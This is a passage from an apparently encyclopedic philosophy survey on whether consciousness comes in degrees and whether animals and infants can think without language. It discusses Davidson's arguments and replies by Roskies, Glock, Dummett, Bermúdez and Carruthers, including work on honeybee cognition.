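B and C have equal totals only because every dimension is counted the same. Counting memory double gives 8 for B and 9 for C, while counting recombination double gives 9 for B and 7 for C. The scores give no reason to prefer one set of weights. Adding them up also assumes that a point of memory is worth as much as a point of recombination, whereas the partial ordering uses only the order within each column.

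Rankings also depend on the number of dimensions. *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes a later framework by Dung and Newen with ten dimensions, which cover both how an animal processes information and what it experiences. Adding a dimension can never make B and C rankable, but it can undo an existing ranking. For example, A would no longer rank above B if it did worse than B on a fourth test.

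With many dimensions, it could be rare for one species to rank above another on all of them. If the dimensions were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two randomly chosen species would lead on every dimension in 1 case out of 16 with five dimensions, and in 1 out of 512 with ten. Real dimensions are probably related, which would make such rankings more common. Birch and colleagues suggest, for example, that richer integration across time may help a species evolve a higher grade of self-consciousness.

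So the appeal to dimensions is a good objection to any scale that ranks every species, but it doesn't show that "more conscious than" never makes sense. Human beings and octopuses may be like B and C.

### More of what?

One creature could rank higher than another on every dimension of consciousness without being more conscious. Lee distinguishes degrees of consciousness from features of consciousness that come in degrees. Pains vary in intensity and sounds in loudness, but someone at a rock concert is not more conscious than someone in a quiet room just because they hear louder sounds. *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness* treats consciousness as both graded and multidimensional. To establish degrees of consciousness in Lee's sense, such an account would have to show that its grades measure consciousness itself and not just some other feature of conscious creatures.

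Unity is a doubtful measure of how conscious an animal is. Birch and colleagues leave open the possibility that every bird is a pair of conscious subjects that cooperate closely. If so, a pigeon would have less unity than a mouse, but it would be odd to call it less conscious, since one could equally say that it contained twice as much consciousness.

Selfhood can also be described in grades. At the lowest, an animal registers the difference between what happens inside and outside its body. At a higher grade, it is aware of its body as an object that persists in the world, and at the highest, it is aware of itself as the subject of a stream of experiences. It is unclear whether these grades are increasing amounts of one thing or different abilities that usually appear in that order. Millière's *Are there degrees of self-consciousness?* examines the common assumption that they are amounts,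 which philosophers make when they speak of "thin" or "minimal" self-consciousness.

Lee proposes, roughly, that amounts of a property are degrees of consciousness only if being conscious consists in having some of that property. Whether consciousness comes in degrees then depends on what consciousness is. Lee argues that most current theories imply that it does come in degrees.

Integrated information theory is the clearest case of a theory on which experience comes in degrees. It identifies consciousness with a quantity, which implies that a system with more of that quantity is more conscious. The quantity measures how far a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and speech. Such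 availability seems to come in degrees, although some defenders of the theory think that the brain starts sharing information in this way quite suddenly.

Higher-order theories seem harder to reconcile with degrees of consciousness. If a state is conscious because the creature has a thought about it, then the creature either has that thought or does not. It could have more of these thoughts than another creature, but that seems to make it conscious of more things rather than more conscious.

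Even if most theories imply degrees, this is weak evidence that degrees exist. The theories contradict one another, so most must be false. Researchers also designed them mainly to explain which states are conscious, and may have given little thought to whether some are more conscious than others.

### "More conscious" as a phrase

The objection that such comparisons make no sense is partly about language. Adjectives that combine with "more" or "slightly" are gradable, but they work in different ways. The standard for "tall" depends on what is being described, so a tall child may be shorter than a short adult. "Bent" has a minimal standard, which means that a rod with any bend in it is bent, though another rod may be more bent. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, argue that "conscious" sometimes has a minimal standard too.

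If they are right, it is easier to see why people think consciousness is all-or-nothing. A creature with even the faintest experience is conscious without qualification, just as a rod with even the slightest bend is bent. Someone who noticed only this might well conclude that one creature cannot be more conscious than another.

Lee and Mankowitz also consider an objection based on the phrase "something it is like", which philosophers use to define experience. It sounds wrong to say that there is "more something it is like" to be a dog than to be a fish. But the problem may be the grammar of the phrase, since one rod can be more bent than another even though nobody says that there is "more a bend" in it.

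Grammar cannot settle whether consciousness comes in degrees, and Lee and Mankowitz treat how their argument bears on that question as a separate matter. People might have a meaningful comparative for a property that turned out not to vary. Still, if "more conscious" is meaningful, those who reject degrees cannot dismiss the claim as a misuse of words and have to argue that no creature is more conscious than another.

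### Gradual evolution and differences in kind

Many people think that evolution has already settled whether human and animal thought differ in degree or in kind. Their argument might run as follows:

1. If human thought differed in kind from animal thought, there would have been a first creature with human thought, whose parents had only the animal kind.
2. Evolution does not make such a large change in a single generation.
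3. So human thought does not differ in kind from animal thought.

In *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, a comment on a paper by Glock, Geert Keil rejects this use of evolution, although he agrees that mental abilities come in degrees and probably evolved through intermediate stages. He notes how often writers on animals use phrases such as "in an attenuated sense" and "at least rudimentary kinds of". Children also pass through intermediate stages. Keil thinks there is no fact of the matter about which day a boy he calls Little Hanjo first acted for a reason.

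Keil compares such cases with the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but if one removes enough grains, no heap is left. His own example is a line of men running from the bald actor Telly Savalas to the shaggy mountaineer Reinhold Messner, in which neighbours look exactly alike. Baldness doesn't end at any particular man, yet Savalas is clearly bald and Messner clearly is not. Similarly, Latin and Italian are different languages, even though no Roman mother spoke Latin to a child who answered in Italian. The mistake in the argument from evolution is therefore its assumption that there must have been a first creature with human thought.

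A gradualist has a good answer to the hair example. Baldness depends on how much hair a man has, so Savalas and Messner differ only in degree, even though the difference is large. If each generation of our ancestors had slightly more of the same ability than the one before, the first and last generations would also differ only in how much of it they had.

But it need not have been the same ability all along, as flight in birds showed. To rule that out, the gradualist has to show that our ancestors already had some of this ability. Studies of living animals might support that claim, but the fact that evolution was gradual does not support it alone.

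Keil goes further. He thinks that until somebody solves the paradox of the heap, nobody can say what separates a vast difference in degree from a difference in kind, and the whole question is ill-defined. He also uses this point against Glock, whom he counts among those who see only differences of degree. Glock requires a rational animal to behave flexibly and respond to changing circumstances, which separates dogs and crows from animals with rigid behaviour. Keil says that Glock has therefore merely drawn a line between kinds at a different place in the animal kingdom.

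This probably goes too far. Having none of something is clearly different in kind from having some. A photon has no mass and an electron has very little, and that difference is not vague. Keil could reply that mental abilities are often vague at the bottom, so that it may be unclear whether a fruit fly has a little flexibility or none. That is true of flexibility, but it need not be true of every ability. Keil himself holds that other animals cannot have a huge class of beliefs and intentions, because they lack the necessary concepts and cannot acquire them. If he is right, other animals have none of those beliefs, and the difference between them and humans is definite.

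## Davidson's case that thought requires language

Donald Davidson went much further than Keil, who denies other animals only some kinds of belief. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that a creature cannot have any thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another. He returned to the subject in "Rational Animals" (1982).

Davidson's view sounds like Descartes's, but he did not believe in immaterial souls. As Pérez (2005) explains in *Is Thought without Language Possible?*, Davidson thought that to have a belief is to be in a physical state that an interpreter can also describe in mental terms. By "thought" he meant only propositional attitudes, not sensations. His arguments therefore give no reason to doubt that a dog feels pain, and he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures that lack thoughts or language.

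Davidson approached thought by asking how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker whose language nobody has translated. When the speaker says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, the interpreter can take the word to mean "rabbit" only if she assumes that he has noticed the rabbit, so she has to work out his meanings and his beliefs together. She starts by assuming that he is fairly rational and usually right about what is in front of him. Davidson thought that what people believe is what such an interpreter could find out in good conditions. So when he asked what evidence there could be for a dog's beliefs, he was also asking what it would be for the dog to have them.

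### One tree, several descriptions

A report of someone's belief can turn from true to false when we replace one name for a thing with another name for the same thing. Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero, but she may not believe that Clark Kent is one, although Clark Kent is Superman. Philosophers call this feature of belief reports *opacity*. Davidson used it in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

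1. Anyone who has a belief about a thing thinks of it in some ways and not in others.
2. Only speech provides evidence fine enough to show in which of these ways a creature thinks of the thing.
3. So if a creature does not speak, nobody has adequate grounds for attributing one such belief to it rather than another.

The oak that Malcolm's dog barks up happens to be the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asked whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as last time. He found it hard to make sense of these questions about a dog, though we could put them to a person. Even a person's actions leave much open until she speaks. In "Thought and Talk" Davidson described someone pulling on both ends of a string, who may be trying to break it or holding a contest between her left and right hands.

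Some of Davidson's questions about the dog are not so hard to answer. A dog presumably has no idea how old trees are, so it does not think that the cat went up the oldest one. If it does think that the cat went up that oak, then replacing "that oak" with "the oldest tree" turns a true report of its thought into a false one, as opacity requires. It is less clear whether the dog thinks of the oak as the tree the cat climbed last time, but we could look for evidence. If the dog ran to the oak whenever it lost sight of the cat, even when the cat had gone the other way, it would seem to remember where the cat went before. Behaviour can therefore distinguish some ways of thinking of a tree, although far fewer than speech can.

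Davidson would have said that such tests only show what the dog can tell apart. He pointed out elsewhere that even a periwinkle behaves differently in different circumstances, and nobody credits periwinkles with beliefs. But that reply changes the question from how finely the evidence distinguishes one belief from another to whether there is reason to think the dog has beliefs at all.

In *Davidson on Believers*, the philosopher Roskies makes the simpler objection that even if thoughts and sentences both have definite, opaque contents, thought needs language only if nothing except language could have such contents. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that thinking uses an inner system of symbols, a "language of thought", which a creature could have without being able to speak or understand a word. Roskies also doubts that all of our own beliefs have definite contents. A woman who sees a man leave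 a shop may believe that he was in a hurry, and there may be no answer to whether she thought of him as the man in the grey coat or as the man by the door.

Glock accepts that opacity is relevant to how far thought depends on language, but in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* he concludes that it does not prevent animals from having simple thoughts. This seems right. If a dog's behaviour supports only rough distinctions, we should attribute only rough thoughts to it.

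### The beliefs around a belief

One could try to avoid choosing a description by saying, of that oak, that the dog thinks the cat went up it. The words "that oak" would then be ours and not the dog's. Davidson replied that the dog must still pick out the tree somehow, and asked what description would suit it. Could it believe that the thing is a tree? He thought this impossible unless the dog also had many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. This is the start of a second argument:

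1. A belief has the content it has only because of its place in a network of related beliefs.
2. So a creature has a particular belief only if it has many of the others that give that belief its content.
3. If a creature does not speak, nobody can tell whether it has enough of them.
4. So nobody can establish that such a creature has the particular belief.

The network includes beliefs about particular things, such as the belief that the cat that was running a moment ago is still nearby. It also has a logical structure. If someone said that the cat was up the oak, and saw nothing odd in adding that no cat was up any tree, we would be unsure what she believed. Davidson inferred that anyone with even one belief has a largely correct logic. People do hold irrational beliefs, but he thought we can recognise these only against a background of rational ones.

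The argument is right that a creature cannot have one belief without having others. A creature that knew nothing else about cats or trees could hardly believe that a cat had gone up a tree. But Davidson admitted that there is no fixed list of beliefs that someone must have in order to think about trees. A three-year-old who says that the cat is up the tree believes it, even if she doesn't know that trees need water and has never seen one burn. A dog may know that it can't run through a tree, that cats climb trees and that it can't follow them. Without a fixed list, it is hard to say which missing belief disqualifies the dog.

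Davidson could say that whatever the dog believes, it is not about *trees*, and he may well be right. Perhaps the dog groups trees with telegraph poles and high walls, as things cats climb to escape, and English has no word for that group. Glock makes a similar concession in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, where he calls it incongruous to describe even a simple animal thought in our words, because those words have connections that go beyond anything the animal does. But if describing the belief as about trees attributes too much to the dog, we should look for a more modest description rather than conclude that there is nothing to describe.

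The claim that nobody can tell which beliefs a silent creature has is also too sweeping. In a 1974 paper, Davidson gave the example of trying to learn, without asking, whether someone believes there is a largest prime number, which nobody has any idea how to do. But a dog needs no beliefs about prime numbers to believe that a cat is in a tree. It needs closely related beliefs, about where cats go and how long they stay there, and those are much easier to test by watching what the dog does. The tests would not be conclusive, but evidence seldom is. Roskies compares such evidence to the rash that often comes with Lyme disease. Some people with the disease have no rash, and many people with rashes do not have the disease, but a doctor would still be foolish to ignore a rash.

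Networks of belief also differ in size, so this argument does not easily support a sharp line at language. Davidson wrote that having some propositional attitudes is dramatically different from having none, because they come in large sets, but he allowed that there are borderline cases. If what matters is how many beliefs a creature has and how connected they are, a creature with a few dozen connected beliefs falls somewhere between a snail and an adult human. Speech would greatly enlarge the network, but the argument so far does not show that the network must begin with speech.

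### The coin in the pocket

Davidson relied most on an argument about the concept of belief. Pérez and Roskies reconstruct it in nearly the same way:

1. A creature that has any thoughts has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has any thoughts has language.

Unlike the other two arguments, which are about evidence, this one, if it succeeds, shows that a creature without language has no thoughts, however cleverly it behaves.

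Few people will dispute the first premise, since one can hardly want or fear something without believing anything about it. Davidson used surprise to support the second. Suppose a man believes that there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds nothing and loses the belief. To be surprised, he must also notice the contrast between what he believed and what he has just found out, which means that he now believes his earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief. A loud bang could startle him without his having believed anything, but Davidson claimed that no creature could have the stock of beliefs that thinking requires without being open to surprises like the one about the coin.

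The coin example shows that surprise, as Davidson describes it, requires the concept of belief, but it is less clear that believing does. The man might have emptied his pocket, found no coin and walked on to the cash machine without thinking about his earlier belief. He would still have believed, until he emptied it, that he had a coin. Pompe-Alama (2015), in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, asks why a creature should need the concept of belief simply to believe something. Roskies suggests instead that a creature must be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs.

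As Pérez presents Davidson's argument, a believer must be ready to change its mind when new information comes in, and so must be able to distinguish what it merely believes from what is true. But the ability to change one's mind does not obviously include the ability to make that distinction. People often change their minds about small things, such as whether the kettle has boiled, without reflecting that their previous opinions were false.

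A defender might answer that such changes count as correcting a mistake only in a creature that can recognise mistakes. Young vervet monkeys often give alarm calls to the wrong animals at first, and they improve with age, apparently with some help from adults. Davidson would not have counted this improvement as evidence that they grasp what an error is. In "Seeing Through Language" (1997) he compared toilet-training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The dog and the bathtub both behave better afterwards, but neither has learned that its earlier behaviour was incorrect.

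This is a fair warning against seeing judgement in every improvement, but it does not explain why the *concept of belief* should be the test. Suppose the dog at the oak hears a rustle, looks round and runs to the maple. It has registered that the cat is not in the oak and acted accordingly. To do that, it needs some sense of where the cat is, but it does not seem to need any thoughts about its own state of mind. Someone who insists that it does must give a separate reason for requiring them.

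### Triangulation

Davidson supported the third premise, that the concept of belief requires language, with an idea he called *triangulation*, after the surveying method. An observer fixed in one place can see what direction an object is in but not how far away it is. If he can move, he can sight it again from a second place, and the object is where the two lines of sight cross. Davidson thought that our idea of an objective world arises in a similar way, but requires two creatures. Each responds to the same object and to the other's responses, and language connects the two creatures as the baseline connects the observer's two positions.

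Davidson wanted triangulation to explain two things, one of which is what a thought is about. When a dog barks at a cat, the causes of its barking include the cat, the light the cat reflects, the image on the dog's retina and the signals in its nerves. It is not obvious why the bark should be about the cat rather than one of the other causes. If a second creature responds to the same cat, the two chains of causes meet at the cat. He illustrated this with a learner who points and asks what something is, and a teacher who answers "A cormorant". The learner might have associated the word with any number of things, and only the teacher can determine which is right.

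Davidson also meant triangulation to explain how anyone gets the idea of being wrong. Murphy's notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each learns to respond to the other's scream as it would to a lion, by climbing a tree. Then, in bad light, one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other can see both the lion and the wrong response, so it has an example of a mistake in front of it. A monkey living alone might misjudge a lion and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it could never think that it had made a mistake.

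These monkeys have no language but seem to illustrate a working triangle, which is a little awkward for Davidson. According to Pérez, he answered that the triangle is necessary for thought but not sufficient, and that the two creatures must also be able to communicate in words. Roskies sees no reason to require words. Two animals hunting together, or a baby and a parent playing with a ball, also respond to an object and to each other, and such joint action seems as likely as talk to give a creature the idea of a world outside itself.

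Her deeper objection is that to compare my responses with yours, I must already take you to be part of the world and not just part of how things seem to me. But that is the distinction triangulation was supposed to provide. Davidson might reply that the responses can interact before either creature draws the distinction. That would explain how triangulation starts, but not how it produces the distinction. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, similarly concludes that triangulation helps only minimally to explain how our thoughts and words get objective content.

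In "Rational Animals", Davidson wrote that to complete his argument he would have to show that communication is the *only* way to acquire the contrast between belief and truth, and he admitted that he did not know how to show this. He added that he had no idea how else anyone could acquire it. Pérez therefore calls the claim that the concept of belief requires language Davidson's weakest premise. Being unable to think of another way is some reason to doubt that there is one, but not a strong one, particularly when nobody has a detailed account of how people acquire the contrast through communication either.

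### What counts as having the concept of belief

Roskies argues that Davidson's case seems convincing only because "the concept of belief" means different things in different premises. In a demanding sense, someone has the concept if she understands that other people can have false beliefs and she can predict what they will do as a result. Psychologists test for this by, for example, asking children where a girl will look for a toy that someone moved while she was out of the room. Most children do not answer correctly until they are about four.

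If belief requires the concept in this sense, two- and three-year-olds have no beliefs. Yet they ask for the green monkey and tell their parents that they think the ball is under the bed. Pérez makes the same point using the order in which children learn mental words. Children usually understand wanting at about two and believing only at about four, so for two years they seem to have desires, and even the concept of desire, without the concept of belief. Pérez regards the reply that a two-year-old's concept of desire is not really ours as an excuse for keeping Davidson's theory.

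Some psychologists think that children understand false beliefs much earlier. Onishi and Baillargeon reported in 2005 that fifteen-month-olds looked longer when an actor did not act on a false belief that she should have had. Roskies acknowledges that the interpretation of this result is open to doubt. But even if infants do understand false beliefs, that would not help Davidson's case, because children of that age have very little language, so the concept of belief would not depend on language.

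In an undemanding sense, a creature has the concept of belief if it grasps that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. This sense is closer to what the coin example suggests. It is at least more plausible that all believers have the concept in this sense, but Roskies argues that having it does not require language. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn put one toy behind a screen and then a second while five-month-old babies watched. When she lowered the screen, the babies looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected outcomes. Roskies concludes that creatures without language can be surprised, and so have as much of the concept of belief as Davidson's argument needs.

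Davidson could resist this because he distinguished surprise from merely being startled, and longer looking might be neither. A system can compare what it expected with what it senses, and keep looking when the two don't match, without taking anything to be false. Looking times show that babies have expectations, but not that they think they were wrong.

But this defence makes it harder to believe that every creature with beliefs has the concept of belief. If a five-month-old who expects two toys and finds one does not show any grasp of the concept, then grasping it takes some further ability, and we need a reason to think that a creature without that ability could not have beliefs. So Roskies seems right that no single sense of "concept of belief" makes both premises convincing, even if her evidence about babies is weaker than she thinks.

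Roskies also considers an intermediate sense, in which a creature has the concept of belief if it can attribute mental states to others, even if it doesn't understand false beliefs. Experiments suggest that a low-ranking chimpanzee will go for food that a dominant one cannot see and leave food that the dominant one can see, so it seems to keep track of what the other knows. Roskies grants that there is no compelling evidence that animals attribute *beliefs* to others, as opposed to goals or knowledge, and that doing so may require language. But she finds no argument that a creature must attribute beliefs to others before it can have any itself.

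Some people would defend Davidson's conclusion more directly, by conceding that we best explain a dog's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs, but denying that it literally has any. Davidson himself replied to the appeal to explanation in a similar way. As the blog Notes from the Wired summarises his reply, an explanation isn't true just because we have no better one. We could also predict the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying that it wants to hit the plane. But engineers can explain the missile's path better without mentioning wants, whereas nobody yet has an alternative explanation that covers nearly as much of what dogs do. So the success of the ordinary explanation is some evidence that it is true, though later discoveries could overturn it.

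### Between mindless nature and thought

Davidson knew that children do not begin to think all at once. In "The Emergence of Thought" he discussed a child who has a few words and says them in the right situations. He thought no one could describe what is going on in that child's head, because we have many vocabularies for describing nature as mindless, and another for thought and intentional action, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between".

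Davidson says that there is something in between things that think and things that don't, and that we cannot describe it. The gap would then be in our words, not in nature. This also fits his remark in *Turing's Test* that thoughtfulness is a matter of degree. Pérez describes his position as a dualism of concepts, not of things. Mental and physical descriptions apply to the same events but follow different principles. We describe people's thoughts by asking what it would be rational for them to think, which we don't do when we describe rivers.

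*Davidson's Challenge*, a set of lecture slides on the origins of mind, presents the problem as more than one of terminology, because both everyday and theoretical ways of describing minds suit fully developed adults. A new word such as "proto-belief" would not help much unless we also knew what follows from having a proto-belief that the cat is up the tree, what the creature can infer from it, and what would make the creature give it up. We can work out most of this for a full belief from the content of the sentence we use to report it. If a child makes only some of the inferences, the sentence implies too much, and we can't fix that by saying that the child believes half of it.

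Davidson was also pessimistic about such an account. He thought that a complete list of physical conditions sufficient for thought would reduce thought to something physical, which was impossible. Pérez is more hopeful, and thinks that an account of how children acquire the concepts of pretending, wanting, knowing and believing, one after another, could fill much of the gap that he did not want to fill. Hutto and Satne (2018), in *Demystifying Davidson*, find the same conflict throughout his work, between emphasising what sets thought apart from the rest of nature and trying to find a place for it within nature.

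If the gap is in our words, Davidson disagrees with Malcolm less than he seems to. He could deny that the dog thinks that the cat went up the oak, while allowing that it is in some state that resembles thinking so. Such a state might be the less perfect kind of thought that Descartes considered. Davidson's remarks do not show that dogs have such states, since his example is a child who is on the way to having full thoughts, and most of us readily accept that she is. But his remarks are compatible with dogs having them, and so are his arguments about opacity and networks.

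### Denial or doubt

Some readers think Davidson never meant to deny that animals think. They read him as a sceptic who held that we could never know whether a creature without speech thinks, and that crediting a dog with beliefs is at best a useful way to predict what it will do. Much of what he wrote supports this reading. In "Thought and Talk" he admitted that some of his considerations did not amount to an argument, and in "Rational Animals" he conceded that they suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". In 1987 he discussed monkeys that cry out at danger and said he was not arguing that they lack intentions or beliefs.

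Other passages count against it. In the footnote about his talks, Davidson says he argued, there and in "Rational Animals", "that only creatures with a language can think". He begins the same paper by agreeing that snails have no propositional attitudes, without adding that we can't be sure. And the conclusion of the argument he relied on most, about the concept of belief, is that creatures without language don't think. The most natural view may be that he believed this, knew he had not proved it, and was more confident about the weaker claim about evidence.

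Scepticism is also hard to combine with the rest of Davidson's philosophy. An interpretationist holds, as Roskies puts it, that a creature has beliefs in virtue of being interpretable. If nothing could ever justify interpreting a dog as having beliefs, then there is no hidden fact about its beliefs for us to be ignorant of, and scepticism requires such a fact. Roskies points out that Davidson often seems to have thought of beliefs as real physical states, which would make sense of scepticism. But then signs other than speech, perhaps including brain activity, could be evidence of beliefs, and it is no longer clear why we could never know whether a dog has them.

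The doubt may also spread to people. Davidson thought that even a speaker's words allow more than one interpretation, because an interpreter can change the meanings she assigns if she makes matching changes to the beliefs. If we cannot know that dogs think because several interpretations remain open, then we cannot know that speakers think either. Davidson did not want that result. He could reply that speech greatly narrows the choice, which is true, but then the difference between the dog and the speaker is one of degree. Or he could say that we cannot make sense of what speakers do without supposing that they have reasons, whereas we could in principle explain what a dog does without supposing this, but that claim needs support from the study of dogs.

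The choice between the two readings affects how we should interpret a creature's silence. If Davidson's denial is correct, a baby who has not yet begun to talk has no thoughts. If only the sceptical claim is correct, the baby may have plenty, and her silence is no evidence that she doesn't. Even the denial allows that a woman who has lost her language after a stroke may still think, since she learned one earlier. A sceptic who accepts only speech as evidence would have to say that nobody can tell whether she thinks, even if she still cooks dinner and looks for her keys in the right coat.

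## Accounts of simpler thought in animals and infants

Davidson believed that we have no way of describing what lies between mindless nature and full thought. Other philosophers have tried, and most of them agree that animals and infants have something simpler than an adult's beliefs. They disagree about what it lacks, and so about what a creature would have to do to show that it thinks.

### Proto-thoughts

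Michael Dummett, in *Orígenes de la filosofía analítica*, the Spanish edition of his book on the origins of analytic philosophy, begins with a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege. A dog can tell whether it faces one hostile dog or several. It might stand its ground against one but retreat from two, and it might look around first, as if to check that there is only one. But Frege thought the dog has no idea what being bitten by one larger dog has in common with chasing one cat, which is what we express by the word "one". So saying that the dog thinks "There is only one dog there" attributes too much to it. Dummett said the dog has a *proto-thought*, which no sentence expresses exactly because every sentence we might try is too rich in concepts.

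Dummett thought that people have proto-thoughts too. For example, a rower on a crowded river judges how fast the other boats are coming and how to avoid them. She is concentrating hard, but she isn't thinking in words. Dummett suggested that she is imagining movements on top of the scene she sees. Such thinking does not have the structure of a sentence, and it would be awkward to call it true or false, but the rower can still get it wrong.

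Dummett held that proto-thoughts occur only as part of some present activity. A woman on her way to work may suddenly realise that she has left a document at home, and go back for it. In Dummett's view, no animal or infant could do this, because they have only proto-thoughts.

Proto-thoughts still allow a creature to solve problems. Dummett mentioned a pony that came to a cattle grid, lay down and rolled across it. Proto-thoughts also allow a creature to perceive solid objects and expect them to bend, break or move in certain ways. A cat that sees a dog seems to know how the dog is likely to behave, and even what sort of teeth it has. Dummett denied that the cat has the concept of a dog, since it cannot wonder whether all dogs are furry, but credited it with a "proto-concept".

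Some animals seem less tied to the present than Dummett suggests. Peter Carruthers's *On Being Simple Minded* describes birds that remember where they hid hundreds or thousands of seeds months earlier. Once western scrub jays have learned how quickly different foods go bad, they fetch the perishable ones first. Dummett could reply that a jay thinks about its stores only while foraging, but even then it is thinking about food that is out of sight and that it hid some time ago. It is hard to see how an image laid over the present scene could represent how long a worm has been in the ground.

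### Thoughts that behaviour can express

Hans-Johann Glock takes an intermediate position, that animals can have only the thoughts they could express in what they do without words. Malcolm's dog can believe that the cat is up the oak, because it can bark at the tree, jump at the trunk and wait at the bottom. It can't believe that cats are related to lions, because nothing a dog could do would show this belief. So on his view animals can't have thoughts that only words could express, such as a thought about a date or a general law. Glock thinks the simple thoughts they do have are real beliefs and desires, whereas Dummett thought they only resemble them.

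This limit can change as people learn more about an animal. Wittgenstein thought a dog could not expect a beating tomorrow. If someone found an animal that prepared for tomorrow's events in a way that today's needs could not explain, Glock would have reason to credit it with some thoughts about tomorrow.

One might object that a creature could have thoughts it cannot show, as a paralysed person does. Glock can answer that a paralysed person would show her thoughts if she could move. A dog can move, so if nothing it could do would count as believing that cats are related to lions, it is hard to say what it would mean for the dog to have that belief. This answer will convince only people who already think that belief is closely connected with behaviour.

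A more practical difficulty, which Glock admits, is that our words may not suit even the thoughts an animal does express. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1979 that we can state another creature's belief in our own words only if it shares enough of our other beliefs. But Carruthers says that we can describe an animal's belief using concepts the animal may lack. An ape that pokes a stick into a mound to get termites may not have the concept *termite*, but it believes of the termites that they are in the mound, and it wants to eat them. We can then use experiments to find out what it treats as the same kind of thing. Carruthers adds that a creature can have a thought that nobody else can put into a sentence, just as Einstein may have had thoughts that nobody else was able to think.

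### Thinking without words

In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez credited animals and infants with more than Glock did, namely beliefs with definite contents. He thought an observer can often work out those contents by asking what would make an action succeed. For example, a jay that digs beside a stone because it wants a seed has a belief that is true if there is a seed there.

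Bermúdez also thought that animals can reason in a simple way. Suppose that antelope stay away from a pool whenever a leopard is near. A monkey sees antelope drinking there and comes down to drink. A person in its place might think, "If there were a leopard, there would be no antelope; there are antelope; so there is no leopard." Bermúdez thought that an animal could reach the same result without grasping "if" or "not". It needs only to treat presence and absence as opposites, and to have learned that a leopard's presence keeps antelope away. He called this *proto-logic*.

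Bermúdez argued that creatures without language cannot think about thoughts. To check whether a belief follows from the evidence, a thinker has to hold the belief in mind and examine its parts, and he argued that only a sentence, not a mental image or map, displays those parts clearly enough. So on his view, an animal can change its mind when it sees something new, but it can't ask itself whether it had good grounds for its old opinion or think about what another animal believes.

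Bermúdez therefore accepts Davidson's premise that the concept of belief requires language, but rejects his premise that believing requires the concept of belief. This combination is attractive because it explains why language makes so much difference to thinking without making language the source of all thought. The claim about sentences is less secure, because it rests on a survey of the alternatives to sentences, and Bermúdez may have missed some.

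### The generality constraint

An animal can reason in this way only if its thoughts have parts. The monkey must be able to think of both the leopard and the antelope as present and as absent. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a *generality constraint* on such thoughts, under which anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G. For example, someone who can think that Ann is tired and that Ben is hungry must be able to think that Ann is hungry. Otherwise, we would have little reason to say that this person was thinking about Ann rather than having a single unstructured state that Ann's tiredness triggers. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as the number seven being hungry.

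Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, argues that honeybees have beliefs and desires. A bee that has found food dances in a figure of eight on a vertical surface inside the dark hive. The angle between the vertical and her run through the middle of the figure gives the food's direction relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives its distance. Bees also dance for possible nest sites, after inspecting each site's size, dampness, draughts and other features.

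A bee can represent a patch of clover as 400 metres north of the hive and a hollow tree as draughty. Evans's constraint requires that she can also represent the hollow as 400 metres north and the clover as draughty. She can do the first, since bees dance to indicate nest sites as well as food. We can easily think of clover on a windy bank as draughty, but as far as anyone knows, bees consider draughts only when choosing a home, so the bee seems to fail the constraint.

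Carruthers replies that the constraint asks for too much:

1. To have beliefs and desires, a creature must have states made up of parts, and what it does must depend on those parts.
2. We have good reason to think that a state has parts if each part can also combine with some of the creature's other concepts.
3. So a creature can have beliefs and desires without being able to combine each of its concepts with all the others.

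On this weaker form of the constraint, a creature that thinks that *a* is F must also be able to think that something else is F, and that *a* has some other property. The bee meets this condition because she can represent both the clover and the hollow as 400 metres north, and can represent clover in many other places.

Carruthers also argues that human thought is more general because people can suppose things they don't believe. A small child supposes that a banana is a telephone and talks to Grandma on it, and adults suppose things when they make plans. Supposing lets us combine any concept with any other. He infers that this ability evolved in creatures that already had minds, because a creature that could not already form beliefs and make plans would have no use for it.

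The argument also requires that the bee's behaviour depend on the parts of what she represents. Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to leave for a feeder, released them somewhere else, and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction they had been about to take, then flew in loops as if looking for something familiar, and finally flew straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then to the hive. Carruthers argues that a bee could fly straight to the feeder only if she could work out a new route from landmarks she knew. He thinks it implausible that bees have a separate built-in routine for each task, because each routine would have to repeat the same demanding calculations.

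He also cites experiments in which bees ignored dances for food on a boat in the middle of a lake but followed dances for food on the shore. This would suggest that bees compare the location a dance indicates with what they know of the area. However, Wray and colleagues reported in 2008 that bees do not reject dances for such unlikely places, so the radar flights are better evidence.

Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, replies that bees do not meet the generality constraint and that Carruthers has not shown how to individuate their concepts, or say which concept is which. The first objection has little force against Carruthers, who has argued for a weaker constraint. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, he argues that some versions of the constraint are poorly motivated and that the others support the claim that invertebrates have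 concepts. *Varieties of the generality constraint* also warns against appealing to the constraint without specifying a version.

The complaint about individuation is more serious. To fly to the clover, a bee may need only to represent a place as worth visiting. If so, it would be wrong to say that she thinks of anything as clover. Carruthers could accept this and describe her belief from the outside, as he does with the ape. But almost all the information we know a bee can combine is about where things are and how good they are, and a map with movable pins has that much structure. So meeting the weaker constraint shows only that a bee's representations have parts, and whether they are beliefs depends on what else she can do with them.

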